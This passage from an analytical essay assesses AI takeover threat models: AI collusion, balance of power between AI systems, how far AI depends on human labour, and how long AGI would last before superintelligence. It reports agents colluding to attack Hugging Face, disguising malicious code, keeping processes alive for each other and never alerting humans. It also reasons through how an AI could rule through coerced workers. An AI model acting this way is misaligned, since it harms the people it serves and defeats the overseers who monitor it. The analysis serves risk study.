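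AI systems might cooperate for a while if each expected to gain. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025), language models acted as sellers in a simulated market. They colluded more when they could message one another, and the amount of collusion also varied with the model and with pressures such as oversight. Keeping prices high is an easy deal because every seller profits immediately and can see whether the others are keeping to it. Cooperating on a takeover is much harder because the benefits come at the end, the partners have to hide what they are doing, and one of them can gain a lot by telling the humans.

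Wijk and colleagues found that most of the July agents gave their discoveries away without asking for anything in return. A few made explicit trades, such as two agents that each agreed to keep a process running for the other. The free sharing may depend on agents seeing each other as peers with the same problem. It is unclear whether a model would treat a rival company's model the same way, and the attack provides no evidence on this because all the agents came from OpenAI.

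### Whether other AI would defend people

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, an AI that attacked humanity would also have to defeat the AI systems that stayed loyal. This balance-of-power objection is a good answer to scenarios in which one system escapes and defeats everyone else.

Karnofsky replies that having many companies own the AI systems doesn't help if the systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against them. In that case, he writes, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

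Suppose AI systems control 60% of the resources that matter in a conflict, humans control 40%, and the side with more resources wins. If every AI system either attacks people or defends them, the attackers need more than 50% of all resources, which is about 83% of what AI systems control. If AI systems control 90% of all resources, the attackers need only about 56% of the AI-controlled share. As people hand over more resources, the result depends more on how the AI systems divide between the two sides.

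Neutral systems change the result much more. If the systems that don't attack stand aside, the attackers have to outweigh only the humans, which takes about 67% of AI power in the first case and about 11% in the second. Other AI therefore has to do more than decline to attack if it is to protect people, and the July attack is discouraging on this point. Most of OpenAI's agents never joined the message board, but none of those that did alerted a human, not even the one that refused to take part on ethical grounds.

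The two sides also make different assumptions about correlated misalignment, meaning how likely AI systems are to go wrong together. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of building an AI that would turn on humanity. If the chances are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one will, but only a 0.1% chance that all three will. If one system did turn hostile, people would usually have two loyal ones to help them against it. If the same flaw in a common training method causes every case, there is a 10% chance that all three turn hostile and no chance that only one does. The balance-of-power objection assumes something close to independence, while Karnofsky's reply assumes something close to a shared flaw.

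The truth is probably in between, and it may depend on the kind of AI. Copies of one model are close to Karnofsky's case. Rival companies' models are further from it, because they may have the same fault but different goals. People therefore get more protection from a few different models than from millions of copies of one, but they lose much of that protection if every company uses the same model or copies the same training method.

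A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that every later AGI must either be safe or face earlier AGIs that can stop it. That depends on whether the earlier AGIs are aligned well enough for people to trust them with the task, and on whether attack is easier than defence. Having as many defenders as attackers is not enough if an attacker can release a new pathogen in one city while defenders have to protect every city.

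The July attack offers mixed evidence about AI defenders. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a model that checks another model's risky actions before it takes them, was not running during the attack. OpenAI later tested the reviewer on a set of records from the incident, and in these preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Monitoring also depends on people responding to alerts, and they ignored the one on 27 June.

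GPT-5.6 Sol did worse as an investigator. Wijk and colleagues found that it often took the side of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless, Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved the change. The researchers saw no sign that either copy was lying. But an AI that easily adopts the attackers' point of view is a weak defender even if it doesn't want to betray anyone, and a model from another company might do better.

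It is also hard to predict which side an AI will take. Karnofsky's comparison with a revolution suggests that an AI could change sides very quickly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can happen in a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will riot if one person already is, another if two are, and so on up to 99, so the whole crowd ends up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the riot stops after one person, even though the rest of the crowd is the same.

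Something similar happened on the message board, where about 20% of the agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face before one of them showed that it could read the company's files. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. Anyone surveying the agents the day before would have badly underestimated how many would join. AI systems that defend people only because an uprising looks hopeless might likewise change sides as soon as it stops looking hopeless. A few defenders that would never join could matter far out of proportion to their number.

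## Whether AI could hold power while it depends on human labour

Even if every AI system in the world joined the same uprising, they would still depend on people to maintain the power stations. AI runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need cooling, and on electricity from a grid that people repair every day. An AI that killed everyone before machines could do this work would eventually stop running. If everyone died tomorrow, much of the grid would probably fail within days, and a data centre with its own power supply would last only until an essential part broke.

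Dung's prediction of extinction assumes AI that does not rely on human labour. He finds it hard to think of a reason for such an AI to keep disempowered people alive. An AI that still needed electricians and miners would have a strong reason to keep them alive. Whether it could rule them until it replaced them would depend on how many it needed and how soon it could do without them.

### What self-sufficient AI would need

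In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined a self-sufficient population of AI systems in Planned Obsolescence as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers both the software and the physical equipment, including chips, chip factories, power plants and robots.

Such a population would first have to avoid powering down, using robots to repair and eventually replace its power supply, chips and buildings. To multiply, it could start by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, it would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. To keep growing, it would then have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry,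 and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what humans know.

Ability alone would not be enough. A model might know how to run a power station but have no robots to replace the people who did all the work there if they died. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as they can, with a delay of at most a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would probably disagree with her about the future rather than about the meaning of a word.

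Cotra accepts that forecasting a takeover would be more direct than forecasting self-sufficiency, but what counts as a takeover is unclear. She prefers self-sufficiency because it is fairly well defined and still closely connected to the danger, since AI systems that wanted to survive would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person. People might also notice the steps towards self-sufficiency that an AI would have to take if it tried to seize power this year. But she accepts that AI could take over the world and keep firm control while it still depended on people for physical work, so anyone who waits for self-sufficiency before worrying may wait too long.

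### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divides the path to full automation into stages by considering what would happen to an industry if all the people left. Her main example is farming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's farms produce 100 million tonnes of food a year. If the people stopped working today, the tractors would stand idle and the harvest would be zero. If the machines disappeared instead, people would have to farm like medieval peasants and might produce 5 million tonnes.

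| Stage | Harvest without people (million tonnes) | Harvest without machines (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 5 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 5 |
| Parity | 6 | 5 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

Adequacy is the stage at which machines can first produce something without people, however little. Parity is the stage at which losing the machines begins to reduce output more than losing the people would. Supremacy is the stage at which removing the people raises output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a good chess program down.

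Parity is a weaker milestone than it sounds. In the example, the machines reach it when they can bring in 6% of the normal harvest, and a country that relied on them would starve. Cotra had earlier set a much stricter standard for the full automation of AI research, which required that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed.

She applies the three stages to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. Production includes chips, electricity and everything else needed to make and run AI. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may even have reached it, since nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could probably learn mining, electrical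 engineering and chip making from far less data than today's models need. Reaching the three production milestones would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. At production supremacy, Cotra says, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI could take over trivially.

Self-sufficiency requires somewhat more than adequacy in production. Suppose AI systems run on 10 million chips, and a tenth of the chips fail each year. If the factories could make 200,000 chips a year without people, they would be adequate, but the stock would shrink towards 2 million. To increase the stock, the AI systems would have to make more than a million chips a year and replace worn-out factories and robots. Supremacy in AI research would not help with any of this until people or AI systems built the machinery.

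### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

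They disagree much less about software. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects it to lack bodies. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. The robots worked well and needed no breakthrough in hardware, so he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars, because getting from 99% of cases right to 99.99% took far longer than people expected.

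Robot hands are one obstacle. Lee points out that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and one argument in the debate is that engineers have no sensors that could record the data a robot would need to learn from. Other sensors might compensate, as lidar and radar do for self-driving cars that see less well than people. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots have worse brains than bodies, in which case better AI would make the existing hands more useful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) provides some evidence for this, mentioning a company that achieved high-precision work with simple grippers.

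Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. But people would have to do much of that redesigning while they were still around, so AI would need their cooperation to become self-sufficient this way.

### Counting the robots

Cotra and Lee both want to track global production of humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against relying on that trend, because it started from a tiny base and most of the robots were for research or marketing, not useful work.

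Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three for the first half of the year: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint, which supplied the middle figure, counted over 38,000 in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter shipments matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be about 54,000, more than three times the estimate for 2025.

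Most of that growth came from robots that serve or guide the public, which is poor evidence that AI could run a mine. The manufacturer Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots at a Chinese theme park by the end of the year. Counterpoint says that robots for factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, though it expects more of them in 2027. Another research firm, Frost & Sullivan, found that revenue from production work was growing faster than revenue from other uses, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). Both findings could be true if production work started from almost nothing.

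The research firm IDC now forecasts that more than 750,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2030, about 50% above its previous forecast, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*. If output then doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040. Lee has roughly those numbers in mind when he says it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to robots everywhere. He and Cotra differ little on how fast production could grow, and disagree mainly about whether the prototype exists yet. If a few million robots were enough, as Cotra suggests, the world could have them by about 2032 at that rate.

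Humanoid production could grow faster. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think the world could then clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. The current supply would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

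People still build the robots in these projections. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, not counting the people who build the factories. Robots could gradually replace these workers too, but an AI could hardly assemble the first few million robots in secret.

### Repairs and unwritten knowledge

A large fleet of robots would be of little use if it kept breaking down. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out, and compares it with a human body, which can work for decades and heals from a cut finger. If a robot runs for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot 20 hours, the fleet spends a fifth of its working time on repairs. If each repair took more than 100 hours, the robots could not keep themselves running, no matter how many there were.

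Manufacturers are working on this. In late November the Chinese company UBTECH introduced the Walker S3, an industrial humanoid that it says can work for up to eight hours and swap batteries in 30 seconds. 聯合新聞網 reports that the robot's detachable arms are supposed to cut repair time by 76%. A cut that large would reduce repairs in the example above from 20% of the fleet's time to about 5%. The Walker S3 figures are the company's own claims, and faster repairs help less if the robot often needs them.

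Chip making poses a different problem. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then because it is profitable. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so anyone who could open new factories without waiting for experienced staff would make a lot of money. She also expects AI to get better at working things out by reading, experimenting and failing a few times. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but doubts that automating routine work would achieve much. He assumes that the factories have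 already automated most of it and that the remaining work is largely repairs that depend on experience.

Cotra's answer is stronger for chips than for the thousands of ordinary products that chip factories and power plants need. Few companies would train a special model to make one kind of valve. She expects general-purpose robots to handle such jobs, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time. If those robots arrive late, the lack of a valve could stop a power station, just as the lack of a chip designer could stop progress in AI.

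Superintelligence might avoid much of this. Cotra suggests that very capable systems could direct laboratory research from a data centre and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so never need millions of humanoid robots. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built anything like these machines, so this possibility increases the uncertainty more than it supports either date.

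### Ruling through human workers

An AI without enough robots could direct human workers instead. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do so that they need no special training. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything a person can at a reasonable cost.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did nearly all the physical work. Lee thinks the number is more likely to be in the tens of millions, though he isn't sure. Even if robots do 99% of a job, someone has to be there for the other 1%, and the jobs are spread around the world. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile, it needs a person at the mine there. Growth can also offset the labour saved by automation, since an industry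 that automates 99% of its work and then expands a hundredfold needs as many people as before.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She would like researchers to map the whole production process and track how that number falls, because it affects what a takeover would require. An AI that needed only a few thousand people might manage with a small group of willing defectors, or with captives. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, much less than large technology companies spend on data centres, while paying 50 million people that much would cost $50 trillion, a large part of world output.

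An AI might not have to pay workers so well, though. Most people who keep the electricity running today do it for an ordinary wage, and many of them dislike the government or company they work for. An AI that controlled the banks and food supplies could leave people in their jobs and pay them as usual. It would only need them to come to work, which is much easier to arrange than loyalty. A persuasive AI might not even have to tell them that it was in charge.

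### Whether the workers could end it

Lee hopes people would not put up with being directed through an earpiece. If they all refused, the AI would lose its power supply, so its rule would not be permanent in the sense used here, which is that people have no realistic way to end it. But refusing may not be realistic, because people would depend on the same power stations for water, heating and hospitals. An AI with six weeks of fuel and spare parts could outlast a strike by people with one week of food.

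Human rulers have depended on unwilling workers too. In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about half a million enslaved people and some 30,000 white colonists. The revolt that began that year ended both slavery and French rule, but the colonists had kept control for roughly a century before it. An AI would have some advantages over them, since it could watch every worker at once and would not grow old. But a single worker in a power station or chip factory can do enormous damage, and an AI that relied on a few thousand specialists could not easily punish them without hurting itself.

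The AI would also have an incentive to build robots while in power. Its rule could then become permanent even if people could have stopped it at first. Suppose people have a 10% chance of overthrowing it each year until it no longer needs them. If it needs them for ten years, it has about a 35% chance of lasting that long, but if it needs them for fifty, the chance is about 0.5%. With a yearly risk of 2%, the chances are about 82% and 36%. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are for a world where people are in charge, so they don't apply directly. An AI government might put far more of the economy into robots, while its workers might do their best to slow the work down.

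Workers who understood that every robot they built would weaken their position would have a strong reason to act early. The AI could promise to look after them when it no longer needed them, but nobody could enforce the promise. Some might accept it anyway, especially if they would otherwise go hungry.

### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, have studied whether AI could cause the most extreme outcome, human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

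The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus of the world's warheads. They considered pandemics a plausible threat, although an AI would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but much more potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable if an AI got enough of them made and inspectors didn't stop it.

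Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

They concluded that causing extinction would be immensely hard but not impossible, and that someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

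The last requirement resembles the self-sufficiency that Cotra's AI needs to survive, but RAND's AI must do without people so that it can find and kill the survivors of a collapsing society. That might take years, but it would not require an indefinitely growing industry. Machines with solar panels, robots and a warehouse of spare parts might last long enough, even if they slowly broke down afterwards. So an AI would need full self-sufficiency to cause extinction only if it also needed to outlive humanity, as most AIs probably would.

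RAND also considered extinction, which is a much higher bar than permanent disempowerment. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Those survivors would be free to rebuild if the AI had collapsed with everyone else, but not if it was still running and in control of what remained. If Lee is right that the AI would need tens of millions of workers, it would very likely collapse with only 800,000 scattered survivors. If Cotra's lower figure is right, there might be enough people, but the AI would have to find them, and they would have to be near the right machines.

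### What can happen before self-sufficiency

AI could seize governments, armies and banks while people still did most of the physical work. It could keep people alive and powerless for years if they could not organise a refusal to work. To hold power permanently, it would have to remain able to prevent such a refusal for as long as it needed their labour, or become self-sufficient before it lost that ability.

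People who hand over control voluntarily might live comfortably and have no wish to refuse to work. But they keep some bargaining power as long as their work matters, so gradual disempowerment comes much closer to requiring self-sufficient AI than a sudden seizure of power does.

Dependence on human labour therefore gives little support to the view that only a superintelligence could take power. A newly built superintelligence would need the same power grid as an AGI, and the same electricians to maintain it. It might manage human workers better and replace them sooner, but either system would have to keep a great many people alive at first.

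## How long AGI would exist before superintelligence

Suppose a company builds the first AGI in January 2030. If that leads to superintelligence by April, whether AGI alone could disempower humanity hardly matters for planning, because the danger starts in early 2030 on either view. If superintelligence takes until 2040, the danger starts ten years earlier on the view that AGI is enough. AGI would then be the threat to assess throughout the 2030s, and people would have time to prepare for anything stronger.

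Dung's and Karnofsky's arguments don't depend on AGI ever leading to superintelligence. Both writers mention that AGI could speed up AI research, but they treat this only as something that would make a bad situation worse.

A long gap would also make AGI itself more dangerous. If the computing available to run it grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI expects for today's chips, the number of copies would rise by about a third in three months and about 450-fold in five years. Over five years people would probably also build many more robots and give AGI many more jobs. In a three-month gap AGI would gain little of this, and if it expected a successor with the same goals, it might do better to wait for that successor.

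### How AI research could feed on itself

How long AGI would exist before superintelligence depends largely on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. A simple model shows under what conditions it would.

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, or fewer but better ones. Let R be all the research on AI software that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

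S = R^r

where r is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. At r = 1.5, doubling the research makes software about 2.8 times better. At r = 0.7, it makes software about 1.6 times better.

If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, the speed of research is proportional to S. Each doubling of R takes twice as much work as the last one, but the AI works 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

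| r | Length of each doubling of research, compared with the last | Time until software is 100 times better, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | About 6.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | About 4.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | About 2.7 years |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about three and a half years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the doublings.

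Nobody knows how much better software would have to become to turn AGI into superintelligence. If a tenfold improvement were enough, it would take about 1.8 years at r = 1.5 and 7.3 years at r = 0.7. The initial speed matters just as much. A million AGIs might double the world's total research on AI software in a month instead of a year, which would make every time in the table a twelfth as long. At that speed, even a hundredfold improvement at r = 0.7 would take a little over two years. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could therefore be short even if r is below 1, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration.

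### Estimates of r

When software and research both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1, right on the border.

Small changes in the inputs can move r above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, measured by how much less computing it takes to reach the same result. One estimate is tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, and another is 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at the largest scale. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 using the first estimate and 0.8 using the second. The estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different parts of the work, but the difference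 shows that a single value of r supports few conclusions.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is computing power for experiments. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, which uses chips that could otherwise run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

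Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, and testing an idea properly takes 1,000 of them for a week. The laboratory can run 100 tests a week, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million AGIs. But the AGIs might choose better tests, catch mistakes before a run starts, or learn more from small experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace extra computing, but their results were inconclusive.

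Some discoveries may also be useful only on larger computers. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster at large scales than at small ones. AIs doing research on a fixed set of chips might therefore run out of improvements they could use. But they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well without more chips, which human researchers have had little reason to do because companies have been buying more chips every year.

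Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. If a program spends half its time on each of two steps and AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the whole program runs only about twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI can improve the other step too.

They also think that AI is more likely, at least at first, to accelerate in narrow abilities than in broad ones. A computer can easily check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but not whether a negotiating strategy would work on a foreign government. AI that improved itself this way might become vastly superhuman at programming and mathematics while staying near human level at judging people. It wouldn't be a superintelligence in Dung's sense, though it could be a very dangerous kind of powerful AI.

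The assumption of fixed hardware, however, makes the model's predicted progress too slow. Revenue from better AI pays for more chips, and AI can help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these feedback loops. In its simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is again a sign that the equations stop describing the world at some point, but the simulation shows that a little automation elsewhere can make up for a weak software feedback loop.

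### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. One is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress that depends on many components can also be limited by the slowest one, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Computers have become enormously faster, for example, while chess programs have improved at a much steadier pace.

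The history of computer chips shows that ideas can get much harder to find without stopping an explosion. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r (doublings of output per doubling of research effort) of about 5. Each researcher achieved less and less, but if the chips themselves had been doing the research, progress would still have accelerated. AI software is a different field, so this is little evidence about its r.

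Thorstad's point about intelligence and resources fits the data on AI quite well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, models gain about 4.5 points each time their effective computing power doubles, so steady gains take exponentially growing resources. But the scale is arbitrary, so a point could be a small improvement or a large one. An intelligence explosion depends on how much a one-point gain speeds up AI research.

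Thorstad's points about slow components and physical limits are good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to end, but they don't establish when. If progress stopped after software had become 100 times better, the result might still be a superintelligence. His case is strongest as a warning against assuming, without evidence, that the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be short.

### How much AI research AI already does

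Most of the evidence comes from AI companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic also says the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But the amount of code is a poor measure of research, since an AI can write a lot of code for experiments that turn out to be useless.

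Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, which is a more relevant figure, though also self-reported. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Making a good decision within a project is easier than choosing a project that will still look worthwhile in a year, so these results don't show how well Claude would direct research by itself.

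AI can also work alone for much longer than before. In 2022, leading models could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). That rose to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Many tasks in AI research, such as cleaning data, take a person a few hours, so a large part of the daily work is now within reach.

The results are uneven, though. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. In one study outside the companies, expert reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. In another, AI attempted four research projects by itself and showed weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out.

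Estimates of how much time AI saves vary just as widely. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. People are bad at judging this. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. Today's models are much better, so they probably do save time, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust the fourfold figure.

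OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't usually give scarce chips to tools they find useless, so this is stronger evidence than a survey. But the share could still be small, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% would also be 100-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find out how large it is now.

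### Whether the acceleration sustains itself yet

While people still do some of the research, better software speeds it up by less than the simple model assumes. Let s be the percentage by which research speeds up when software gets 1% better and the number of people and chips stays the same. Acceleration then sustains itself if

r × s > 1

When AI does everything, as in the table, s is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch index to estimate how close s is to 1 now. Assuming r is 1, they calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

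For a rough estimate of the real figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the gain over those 16 points was fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point was worth about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. On those numbers, s is a little under 0.6, so if people and chips stopped increasing, each doubling of research would take about a third longer than the last.

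The true value is probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that depend on experiments. But this is an average, and the recent value may be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 7% if r were 2.1. The feedback is probably too weak at the moment but getting stronger. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

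AI progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. AI companies have been increasing both their staff and their chips two- to threefold a year or more, which has been enough to keep algorithms improving quickly with little help from AI.

### Forecasts of the gap

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is one of the few attempts to estimate the speed directly. They concluded in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would probably fit more than three years' worth of AI progress into less than one year, but probably not more than ten years' worth. A reader objected that half the inputs to one part of the estimate were guesses by five lab employees, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The criticism is fair, though forecasters who don't use equations have to make the same guesses without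 showing them.

Most other forecasts are about milestones on the way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) put his median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028, about 1.5 years earlier than his median three months before. He means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. Both also moved up their forecasts, by about 1.5 years, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Dung means by AGI.

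In May, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. But a successor might be only slightly better, so this is not a forecast of superintelligence. In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predictions, estimated the chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. They answered before most of the recent progress in coding agents, so they might give higher numbers today. Cotra's milestones imply about three years between AI that can just barely do AI research alone and AI that human researchers would only slow down.

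These forecasts don't settle whether the gap would last months or years. A gap of only a few months would require AGI to speed up research enormously from the start, with enough chips for its experiments. A gap of a decade or more would probably require several bottlenecks to persist while investment in new chips slowed. A gap of one to several years requires neither, so it is a reasonable basis for planning, though there is little evidence for it.

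People could also deliberately lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence. According to The Economist, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, though the protesters were not trying to delay superintelligence.

A gap of a few years might still feel short to the people living through it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In its example, if the last hundred years had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

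Institutions would not speed up as much as technology. In 2020, American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required them to announce the meeting 15 days in advance. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a month's delay would bring as much change as ten months do today. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to prepare before AGI arrives, for example by deciding how officials can use AI advisers and removing rules that would slow officials down in an emergency.
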